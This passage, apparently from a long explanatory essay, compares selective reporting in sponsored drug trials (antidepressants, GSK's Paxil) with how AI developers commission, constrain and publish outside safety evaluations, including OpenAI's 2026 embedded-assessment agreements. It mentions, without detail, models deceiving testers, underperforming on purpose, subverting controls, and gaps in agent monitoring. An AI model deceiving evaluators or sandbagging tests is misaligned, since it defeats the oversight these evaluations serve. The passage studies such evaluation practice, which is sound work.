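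Even on OpenAI's reading, the case for release depends on its autonomy tests. OpenAI admits it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That result is a good reason to doubt OpenAI's finding, though a high rank on a benchmark doesn't prove that a model can work unsupervised for long periods.

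Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company can write its own safety plan and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. The attorney general's office declined to tell Nolan whether it was investigating. The Midas Project cannot itself sue OpenAI under SB 53.

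## What does medicine show about studies paid for by the sponsor?

The accusations against OpenAI concern a single company, and no outsider has a full list of the safety tests that AI developers run, so nobody can say how often developers withhold bad results or publish misleadingly good ones. Researchers could count both in medicine, where drug companies often pay for trials of their own products, because a regulator keeps its own record of the trials.

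### What happened to 74 antidepressant trials

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use in its application. It must say in advance how it will measure and analyse the results, including the *primary outcome*, the main measure of whether the trial succeeds. After the trial, it gives the FDA the results and the raw data, and FDA statisticians run their own analyses.

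*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials with what appeared in medical journals. The trials tested 12 antidepressants in 12,564 adult patients. The FDA called a trial positive if the drug clearly beat a placebo on the primary outcome. The trials it called questionable included some that failed on that outcome but did well on several secondary outcomes.

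| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

Of the 36 trials that were not clearly positive, 22 went unpublished, 11 were published as if they were positive, and three were published as negative. A doctor who read every article would have seen 48 of 51 trials, or 94%, reported as positive. The FDA judged 51% of all the trials positive.

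In each of the 11 misleading articles, the drug had failed on the primary outcome, but the article presented another result as the main one. This is much like running several safety tests and reporting one that the model passed. Two of the articles mentioned the failure less prominently. The other nine left it out, so they both withheld a bad result and published a misleading good one, like the invented system card that reports 12% and omits 61%.

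Turner and colleagues measured the drugs' apparent benefit by *effect size*. This is the difference between the average results on the drug and on the placebo, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients' results vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, about a third larger. If patients' results follow a bell curve, a random patient on the drug does better than a random patient on the placebo 59% of the time at 0.31 and 61% at 0.41. All 12 drugs still beat the placebo when the researchers combined the trials, so the benefit was real but smaller than it appeared in the journals.

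The paper's figures also give a rough idea of how much withholding and misleading reporting each contributed. For the published trials alone, the FDA's data gave an effect size of 0.37. Leaving out the unpublished trials therefore raised the effect size from 0.31 to 0.37, and the way the articles reported the remaining trials raised it to 0.41. By this estimate, withholding caused about 60% of the exaggeration.

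Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. They may also have counted as unpublished a few trials that had appeared only in articles covering several trials.

### Newer drugs, and a subtler method

In a follow-up with the same main title, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. All 15 positive trials appeared as positive. Of the 15 others, seven appeared as negative, six went unpublished, and two appeared as positive. The share of such trials that journals reported accurately had risen to 47%, from 8% in the first paper. (The follow-up gives the earlier figure as 11%, because it counts the older trials slightly differently.)

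The exaggeration of the effect size fell from 0.10 to 0.05, and it disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved. The result for approved doses offers limited reassurance, because the FDA approves doses that do well in trials, and companies have little reason to hide those results.

The two failed trials that were published as positive both tested desvenlafaxine. A single article combined their results and departed from the original plan in how it handled patients who dropped out. The combined result was then *statistically significant*, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it. Under the planned method, a drug with no effect would have produced a difference at least as large as the one observed about 27% of the time. The article did report that each trial had failed, but not in the abstract and not until the fifth page of the results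 section. Readers could find the bad results if they read far enough, as they could in the Anthropic system card that Simula criticized for its reassuring headline.

### Do sponsored studies favour the sponsor?

All the antidepressant trials had industry sponsors, so these counts can't show whether independent researchers behave better. Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, addressed that question in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017). The review gathered 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors.

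Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50% of independent studies found that a product worked, about 64% of sponsored ones would. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

The reviewers then compared the studies' methods and found that those of sponsored studies were mostly no worse. Sponsored and non-sponsored studies were similar in how they assigned patients to treatments, followed them up, and how selectively they reported outcomes. Sponsored studies were better at *blinding*, which means keeping people in a trial from knowing who gets which treatment. Cochrane concluded that sponsored studies had an industry bias that the standard quality checks could not explain.

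Those checks can miss much of a sponsor's influence. According to Medical Xpress (2017), the reviewers noted that a sponsor can shape a study through its questions, design and analysis, and through the "spin" in its conclusions. A company could run an otherwise flawless trial that gives the rival drug at too low a dose, much like giving an AI model a weak hacking test. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often, at 0.83 times the rate in other studies.

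A more innocent explanation is that companies may also tend to sponsor trials of the products they have most reason to think will work. Sponsors were not assigned to studies at random, so the review gives stronger evidence that sponsored studies are more favourable than it does about the cause.

### Three trials of paroxetine in young people

The drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold the antidepressant paroxetine in the United States as Paxil. The FDA had approved it only for adults, but doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other patients if they think it appropriate. According to New York's complaint against GSK, American doctors wrote about 2.1 million paroxetine prescriptions for children and adolescents in 2002, and the ones for mood disorders earned the company about $55 million.

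GSK had run three placebo-controlled trials of paroxetine in young people with depression. In Study 377, the drug did no better than the placebo on any measure, and in Study 701 the placebo did better on the main measure. In Study 329, paroxetine failed to beat the placebo convincingly on either primary outcome, but it succeeded on three of five secondary outcomes and on another that GSK added to the analysis. The company recorded "emotional lability", a label that covered suicidal thoughts and acts as well as crying and mood swings, in 6.5% of patients on the drug and 1.1% of those on the placebo.

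The complaint quotes an internal document from 1998 that set a target "to effectively manage the dissemination of these data" and recommended a full article only for Study 329. The article appeared in 2001 and concluded that the drug was safe and effective for adolescents. A memo to sales staff, sent with the article, praised the drug's "REMARKABLE Efficacy and Safety". GSK presented some findings from Study 377 at a medical convention, but by June 2004 it had not published that study or Study 701.

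New York also accused GSK of telling the British and American publics different things. In June 2003, GSK acknowledged in a British press release that there was a difference between the drug and the placebo in suicidal thinking or attempts among young patients. Nine days later, GSK said in an American release that there was no evidence of increased risk *in adults*, and that nobody in the trials of young people had committed suicide. If the American release didn't mention the difference, as New York alleged, it is a good example of a half-truth.

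### Which conduct the law punished

New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline in June 2004. California Healthline's *New York Attorney General Files Suit Against GlaxoSmithKline for Alleged Concealment* reported that this was the first lawsuit to argue that suppressing negative trial results is illegal. The state brought a single claim of persistent fraud, which under New York law includes both misrepresenting and concealing a material fact, so it didn't have to separate the two. It also made the usual argument against a half-truth, that publishing Study 329 without the other two studies had given doctors a false impression.

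GSK settled in August 2004 for $2.5 million, so no court decided whether the argument was right. The settlement was less than 5% of one year's sales for treating mood disorders in young people. American Medical News (2004) reported that the company called the accusations "unfounded" and said it had settled to avoid the cost of defending itself.

The New York Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* covered both withholding bad results and publishing misleadingly good ones. It required GSK to post summaries of its trials online, including older trials that might matter to doctors, and to reflect the data from all relevant trials fairly when writing to doctors about unapproved uses of a drug. The online register would also show changes that researchers made to their methods partway through a trial, according to CMAJ (2004), a Canadian medical journal.

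The federal case ended in 2012 with a $3 billion settlement. In the Justice Department's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations*, the government alleged that GSK had helped prepare a misleading article on a Paxil trial and had not made the data from two other trials available. But GSK pleaded guilty to only three charges, which concerned false and misleading labelling of Paxil, the promotion of another antidepressant, and safety data on the diabetes drug Avandia that the company had left out of required reports to the FDA. The fines below come from the Justice Department's *GlaxoSmithKline Pleads Guilty and is Sentenced to Pay One Billion Dollars* (2012).

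| Conduct | Legal theory | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not publishing Studies 377 and 701 | Concealment, as part of New York's fraud claim | Settlement without admission |
| Misrepresenting Study 329 to doctors | Misrepresentation, in the same claim | The same settlement |
| Misleading labelling of Paxil for patients under 18 | Federal ban on misbranded drugs | Guilty plea; $159.8 million fine |
| Not making data from the two other Paxil trials available | Federal allegation, with no separate charge | No finding of liability |
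| Leaving Avandia data out of required reports | Federal duty to report to the FDA | Guilty plea; $242.6 million fine |

GSK paid a larger fine for leaving data out of the Avandia reports than for misleading labels on Paxil, even though it had given the FDA the Avandia data in other forms. A company with a specific duty to report data can therefore face a very large fine for omitting it. Where GSK had no such duty, prosecutors mentioned its failure to disclose but based the charge on its statements.

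The misleading article has also stayed in the literature after GSK posted full results from its trials of Paxil in young people in June 2004. A reanalysis of Study 329 in 2015 found the drug "ineffective and unsafe" for adolescents, but the journal took another decade to add a warning to the article, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). By then other papers had cited the article 451 times, some of them approvingly. In April 2026, Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* reported that a judge had since dismissed a lawsuit that sought to force a retraction, while the journal's own review was still open.

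### What trial registration changed

A public register lists trials before their results are known, so readers can notice when a trial's results never appear. In disclosure theory, this moves readers from Dye's case, where there may be no result, towards the case where everyone knows a result exists. The American register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but researchers were slow to use it. In 2004 an international group of medical editors announced that their journals would publish only trials registered in advance, and the next year registrations rose 73% in five months. A 2007 federal law required registration for many trials and added a database of results.

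Compliance with the legal requirement to report trial results has been patchy. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, found that of 4,209 trials due to report, 41% met the one-year deadline and 64% reported at any time. Turner and colleagues note that by 2022 the government had left more than $5 billion in potential fines uncollected, and that many journals were still publishing trials that researchers had registered late or not at all.

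The 30 newer antidepressant trials suggest that registering a trial helps get it published but doesn't prevent misleading reporting. The follow-up lists a registry number for 22 of them, and all 22 were published in journals. Six of the eight without a number went unpublished. But both of the failed desvenlafaxine trials that were presented as a success had registry numbers. The sample is small, five of the six unpublished trials concerned one drug, and the unregistered trials may have been older. Turner and colleagues think the new rules probably played a major role in the improvement, though lawsuits and bad publicity might have brought about much of it anyway.

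Researchers can also register one primary outcome and publish another. Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, found discrepancies in 31% of 147 adequately registered trials. They could determine the effect of the discrepancy in 23 trials, and in 19 of those it favoured a statistically significant finding.

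A register therefore makes it easy to spot withheld trials, but it reveals a switched outcome only if somebody compares the entry with the article, which can be slow. Kennedy, in *The FDA considered the key Auvelity trial negative* (2026), describes spending over 200 hours on documents about one antidepressant trial that the FDA judged negative and a leading psychiatry journal published as positive. Registration helps even less when a trial was weak from the start, because researchers can follow a poor plan and report exactly what they promised.

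### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Turner and colleagues could count the missing trials because the FDA had protocols, results and raw data, and outsiders could read its reviews, some only through freedom-of-information requests. No regulator has comparable records for AI. The EU's AI Office receives much less than a full data set, and outside evaluators see only what their agreements with developers allow.

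Even full access for a regulator doesn't protect the public immediately. In 2002, GSK gave the FDA all three reports on Paxil in young people with depression, as part of an application to use the drug for a different condition. The agency first recommended against using Paxil for these patients in June 2003. Until then, most doctors had only the article on Study 329.

Before a drug trial, the company and the FDA also agree on what will count as success, so a later reader can tell with some confidence whether the company switched outcomes. AI developers largely set their own thresholds and replace their tests as models improve, so outsiders often have no earlier commitment to compare a new test with.

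Drug companies and AI developers also have different incentives. A company testing whether an antidepressant works usually wants to find an effect, so a trial that is too small or too short tends to hurt its case. An AI developer testing for dangerous abilities usually hopes to find nothing, so a weak test helps it. The closer medical parallel is a company looking for side effects in its own drug, but there is much less evidence on this. Both antidepressant papers measured only whether the drugs worked. Cochrane found only four papers that compared the reporting of harms, rated their evidence very low in quality, and could not tell whether sponsored studies reported harms more or less favourably than other studies.

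## Who controls an outside evaluation that the developer commissions?

The FDA knew about the failed antidepressant trials because drug companies had to report them. An outsider who tests an unreleased AI model usually does so because the developer has requested the test, paid for it or granted access on agreed terms. This is a *commissioned evaluation*, and the developer can influence it through seven decisions:

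1. who carries it out;
2. who pays;
3. which version of the model the evaluator receives, and with what tools and records;
4. how much time the evaluator has;
5. who sees the draft report;
6. who may remove material from it;
7. who decides whether it appears.

A law can require a developer to bring in outsiders and still leave the first two decisions to the developer, as the Illinois audit rule does. Developers have good reasons to keep some control, such as preventing outsiders from taking their code. But each decision affects the others. An evaluator that is free to publish anything may still have little to report if it was given the wrong version of the model or had only three days to test the right one.

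### Choosing and paying the evaluator

A developer that picks its own evaluator could pick a lenient one, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have done so. In survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it named the American and British government institutes, METR, Pattern Labs and Apollo Research, which specializes in tests for scheming. Several of these have published findings unfavorable to OpenAI.

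The developer may also approve individual evaluators. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is one of four organizations that agreed in November 2026 to work inside OpenAI. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI must approve each member of the Transluce team and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. Any company would want to screen visitors before giving them access to its systems, but it could use the same power to keep out a persistent critic.

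A developer can also influence what an evaluation covers. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that in September OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before the findings are published. Security researchers commonly allow this, because a published flaw helps attackers until somebody fixes it.

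OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers all its outside assessors compensation, as money, free use of its models or both, though some decline it. No payment depends on the results. This removes the most direct incentive to please the company, but assessors may still hope to be hired again. In medicine, company-sponsored studies favour the sponsor's product even when their methods look sound.

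METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. Transluce has a similar arrangement with OpenAI, which covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks but pays neither Transluce nor its staff. An evaluator that turns down fees still depends on the developer for permission to do the work, and it needs money from somewhere else. OpenAI argues that outside assessment needs stable funding. An evaluator that relies on donations may struggle to hire enough people for a large investigation.

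An evaluator can have financial ties to a developer beyond its fees. Goodfire, another of the four organizations, studies the internal workings of AI models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in favour of Goodfire's independence, but readers of its findings should still know about the offer.

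OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announces the four agreements, has a section on conflict-of-interest disclosure and cooling-off periods. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, suggest cooling-off periods to protect trade secrets, which an evaluator might otherwise take straight to a competitor. A period that also covered jobs at the developer would protect readers too, because an evaluator could not expect the developer to hire them soon after they softened a report.

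### FrontierMath and a funder nobody mentioned

The best-known dispute about undisclosed funding is over a mathematics benchmark rather than a safety evaluation. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of very hard original problems written by dozens of mathematicians. Epoch didn't disclose in the first versions of its paper that OpenAI had paid for the work. It added the disclosure on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced its o3 model and a FrontierMath score of about 25%, compared with below 2% for earlier models.

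Critics objected that OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and that some of the mathematicians hadn't known this when they contributed. A company with the answers could train a model on them, and the score would then mean very little.

Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu replied that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and conceded that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to be open with contributors. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that, as a check, it was preparing a separate set whose solutions OpenAI would not have. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the 25% score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

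Epoch tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. This result doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the released model differed from the one in the announcement, and Epoch noted that OpenAI might have used more computing power and a different selection of problems.

OpenAI wanted a high score on FrontierMath, whereas a developer usually hopes for a low score on a test of dangerous abilities. The contract would have caused the same problem whichever score the developer wanted. Until December, readers didn't know that anyone had a reason to want the answers, so they had no reason to ask who had seen them.

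### What evaluators receive, and for how long

Most outside evaluators have tested models through an external interface, much as paying customers do. By default, OpenAI gives evaluators models that it intends to release, but it gives more access for some tests. Before the launch of GPT-5, evaluators of hacking and biological risks received versions with and without safeguards, and several others could read the model's written reasoning, which can reveal that a model is underperforming on purpose.

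The stage of development at which outsiders test a model also matters. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that testers of o3 received early versions and the final launch candidates. But even a perfect test of the final version can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and the danger then depends partly on the company's own controls, which nobody can examine by sending the model questions.

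A short testing period can be just as restrictive. If a model misbehaves once in a thousand runs, a team that can complete 500 runs in three days has only a 39% chance of seeing it misbehave even once. In 30 days, the chance would be over 99%.

A short visit can still uncover a fault, because one clear example is enough to show that the fault exists. In March 2026 a single METR employee spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company hadn't known about. Charnock and colleagues call this the first *embedded assessment* of an advanced AI developer, an evaluation by outsiders who work inside the company with access to its systems, staff and documents.

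METR's second evaluation went less smoothly. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

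Government testers avoid some of these problems. Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute, so it doesn't depend on developers for income, and its staff can work with classified information. But it isn't a regulator. It tests unreleased models because developers let it, and they can release a model regardless of what it finds. It can publish its own research, but the public often learns its findings on a particular model from the developer's system card. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it reports outside findings there "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to decide what is relevant.

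### The agreements of November 2026

After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, whom he considers key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI announced its first four agreements on 16 November.

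Apollo has the broadest question. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment, or the controls on them or their successors. OpenAI's announcement, as Mowshowitz quotes it, turns this into four claims for Apollo to test:

1. training did not reward subversion;
2. strong tests do not bring it out;
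3. models have not attempted it during internal use;
4. monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

For the first stage, OpenAI promised "selected" models and training data, records of its monitoring, and researchers who could explain them.

METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing well.) METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run and the agreed access. The two sides have also agreed in outline on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

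Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour. It can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read their raw reasoning. It can ask for more access during the evaluation, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

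Goodfire's role differs because its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers. It will help monitor and debug training, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but the public shouldn't treat it as an audit.

If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access, redactions or other conditions, Transluce first raises the matter with its contact at the company. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI. Transluce, which describes the committee as independent, can also approach it directly. The committee will receive the unredacted report, so executives can't keep a bad finding from it. That might be useful, since Florida's lawsuit accuses Altman of giving directors false assurances about GPT-4. But the procedure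 doesn't let Transluce take a dispute to anyone outside OpenAI and its foundation.

### Can OpenAI veto a finding?

Some of OpenAI's earlier contracts let it block an outside evaluator from publishing. Under the excerpts it published in November 2025, an evaluator could publish research only after submitting it for "review and approval in writing". OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpts don't limit its reasons for refusing approval. They also treat the contract's terms and everything an evaluator learns from an unreleased model as confidential. An evaluator bound by these terms could be unable to publish a finding or explain why.

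Another excerpt is less restrictive. It lifts confidentiality from academic results that researchers obtain with a publicly available version of the technology, and from most other information after two years. OpenAI has also used its approval power openly at least once. METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 states that OpenAI's communications and legal team required review and approval of the text.

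The 2026 agreements are better for evaluators, at least as Transluce and Apollo summarize them:

| | OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpt | Transluce, 2026 | Apollo, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's power over the report | Written approval | Sees it in advance and may request redactions | May request redactions |
| Grounds for removing material | No stated limit | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
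| May the evaluator describe the restrictions? | Contract terms are confidential | Yes | Yes |

Neither summary gives OpenAI a general right to block a report or to delete a conclusion because it is embarrassing, and Transluce says it has editorial control. But three narrower restrictions could keep a bad finding from the public.

Most importantly, Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Suppose it found that a released model deceived its testers in 2% of cases and an internal one did so in 30%. It could publish only the 2% figure. The Safety and Security Committee would see both figures, but the public could miss the more important one, since the internal model may be more capable.

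Apollo's terms also expressly allow OpenAI to ask for the evidence behind a conclusion to be removed while the conclusion stays. Readers would then have to take Apollo's word for the finding, and OpenAI could dispute it without the public being able to judge who was right.

The third restriction is that Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This makes some sense, because an employee in casual conversation may be wrong and doesn't speak for the company. But it also lets OpenAI decide whether Apollo can publish facts that only OpenAI's staff know.

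Apollo Research therefore puts great weight on what it calls *meta-transparency*, the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it weakens the conclusions. It can do the same for redactions. Readers then learn where information is missing, but not whether it was a trade secret or a very bad result.

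Experience so far suggests that findings unwelcome to the developer do get published. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published in October 2026, reported several gaps in the company's monitoring, including that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the exercise began. This suggests that OpenAI either had no effective veto over publication or was unwilling to use it.

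### Does the access match Altman's promise?

Transluce says the access in its own pilot is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the four assessors' access to OpenAI was very narrow and that only two of them seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If any other employee approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial.

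Von Arx argues that evaluators should talk to staff because staff show them their blind spots. Outsiders can only ask for records they know about, and an engineer may mention in passing that the interesting ones are somewhere else.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027. These are fair defences of a first attempt, but they don't show that OpenAI has kept Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI is doing this voluntarily but concludes that it falls short of the pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements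 as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention the pledge.

The argument soon moved from the terms to how OpenAI was applying them. In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers thought this interpretation could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite result. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called Meinke's description a mischaracterization.

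The published terms partly support both accounts. They list training, safety testing and internal use, which is far more than part of one training run. But they divide the work into two stages and promise only "selected" material for the first. If OpenAI was describing only the first stage, the two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. If it meant the whole four months, Apollo had little basis to judge whether models had attempted subversion during internal use. The public knows about the disagreement only because Apollo kept the right to discuss the limits of its work.

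Anthropic has promised more than OpenAI in one respect, because Amodei committed the company to an ongoing arrangement. The March pilot was much smaller, with one evaluator working for three weeks on a subset of one kind of system. METR has since published another assessment, on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own model development, and NPR reports that it alarmed some people in the field. So Anthropic, too, has let outsiders publish worrying conclusions. Whether evaluators in the ongoing arrangement will get the same access as an employee depends on its terms, which OpenAI's case shows matter more than the promise.

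### Three dismissals over contact with METR

An evaluator's access also depends on whether employees feel free to talk. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) reported that, according to the company, an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

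The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee with a duty to work with an evaluator can still share something the rules forbid, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people who embarrass it. The messages would be much better evidence than either side's description, as would OpenAI's treatment of similar breaches unrelated to safety.

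Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now hesitate to tell an evaluator something awkward. California's SB 53 gives them limited protection. It covers reports to officials and certain colleagues, but not to a private evaluator such as METR, even one the company invited.

An agreement could reduce this problem by stating in advance what staff may discuss and by protecting those who stay within the limits. The approved lists in Apollo's pilot partly do this, since an employee on the list knows that the company has agreed to the conversation, but they also let OpenAI choose which employees the evaluators speak to.

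### Conditions that would limit the developer's control

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of independent evaluators, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. It covers access, independence and transparency but doesn't prescribe particular tests. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot in its final report. If other evaluators do the same, readers will be able to compare the terms of different assessments. The Forum has also endorsed embedded assessments and outlined conditions for making them credible.

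Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. If an evaluator asks for more, they think the developer should either provide it or tell the evaluator its specific reason for refusing. In Transluce's pilot, OpenAI decides on each request, and Transluce's published terms don't mention a duty to give reasons.

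The assessment would run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every three months. This would make it harder for a developer to schedule a visit for a quiet period, or to change its practices once the evaluators have left. Where continuous work isn't yet possible, Charnock and colleagues accept, only as a temporary measure, periodic visits of flexible length with extra visits after serious incidents.

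Their proposal's publication rules resemble the best parts of the November agreements. The developer would see each report before publication and could redact only information that meets a narrow definition of sensitive. The evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers whether any redaction affected the conclusions. The developer would then have to publish a response, including a plan for the recommendations it accepts, and make a senior employee accountable for carrying out the plan. Serious unresolved problems would go to the board or a similar body. As the practice matures, they would also go to a government if the company's own governance fails.

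Developers reasonably object that on-site evaluators take up the time of busy staff, may come across trade secrets unrelated to their work, and may find something that leads to a lawsuit. California has already used OpenAI's own disclosures against it. Charnock and colleagues address the first two objections with supervision, separate workspaces, standard contracts and a staff member to coordinate each visit. The third is harder to address, because an evaluation that could never cause the company legal trouble would have to ignore the most serious problems. They suggest agreeing in advance on how to handle redactions and legal demands for documents.

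Charnock and colleagues also point out that on-site inspection is routine in nuclear power, banking and meat production. In the United States, government inspectors in these industries have a legal right to enter the sites. A bank can't shorten an examination because it dislikes the examiner's questions, whereas an AI developer that regrets an embedded assessment can usually let the agreement expire.

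## Does the distinction survive when the developer commissions the evaluation?

A developer that tests its own model chooses the test, holds the result and reports it. In a commissioned evaluation, the developer and an outside evaluator divide this work. The developer can limit what the test is able to find, and the evaluator then honestly publishes the finding under its own name. Readers can still be misled, even though nobody has hidden a result or written anything false.

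One can test whether the distinction between withholding and misleading exculpation still works at four moments: when the developer decides whether to commission an evaluation, sets its scope, redacts the report, and quotes it. At each moment, one can ask whether anyone withheld a result, whether a statement misleads, and who made it. No statute or court uses this test. The legal rules that help answer these questions come from disputes over mutual funds, deep fryers and company mergers, so they apply to AI evaluations only by analogy.

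### An honest 12%

Suppose the invented model would score 12% on a bare hacking test and 61% with tools and ten attempts, against a threshold of 50%. The developer hires an outside evaluator but allows the model only one attempt at each task and no tools. The evaluator works carefully and reports that the model completed 12% of the tasks. Nobody has run the stronger test, so there is no 61% result to withhold.

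Nobody has withheld a result, and the evaluator's sentence is true. But many readers will assume that an independent evaluator tried as hard as it could. With the same invented figures, a reader who starts with a 50% estimate of danger and thinks the evaluator was unrestricted will lower it to about 9%, although the bare test justifies lowering it only to 48%. A reader who thinks the two kinds of test are equally likely will lower it to 34%, which is still too low.

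This is misleading exculpation without any withholding, just as when a developer testing its own model never runs the stronger test.

Now suppose that a month before hiring the evaluator, the developer ran the stronger test itself, got 61%, and didn't tell the evaluator. The evaluator is just as honest and its report is identical, but the developer has withheld a bad result from both the evaluator and the public. Readers of the report can't tell the two cases apart, though an investigator with access to the developer's files easily could.

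### Deciding whether to commission

Developers' own policies mostly let them choose not to commission an outside evaluation. Charnock and colleagues quote the policies of three companies. Anthropic and Google DeepMind provide for outside evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI "when available and feasible". A developer that skips an evaluation under such a policy withholds no result and makes no statement. The EU's Code of Practice and the Illinois audit rule limit this freedom.

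A developer that decides not to commission an outside evaluation can still mislead readers with a general assurance. If its system card says that independent experts test the company's models, but no outsider tested the model the card describes, the statement is misleading and the developer alone is responsible for it.

Deciding which evaluation to commission can also involve withholding results. Suppose the developer asks three evaluators for a preliminary look, then commissions a full report only from the one that found the lowest score. The developer has withheld the other two scores, even if nobody wrote them up. The full report is also weaker evidence than it seems because the developer chose the evaluator for its low score, just as a pass is weaker evidence when it is chosen from several tests.

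### Setting the scope

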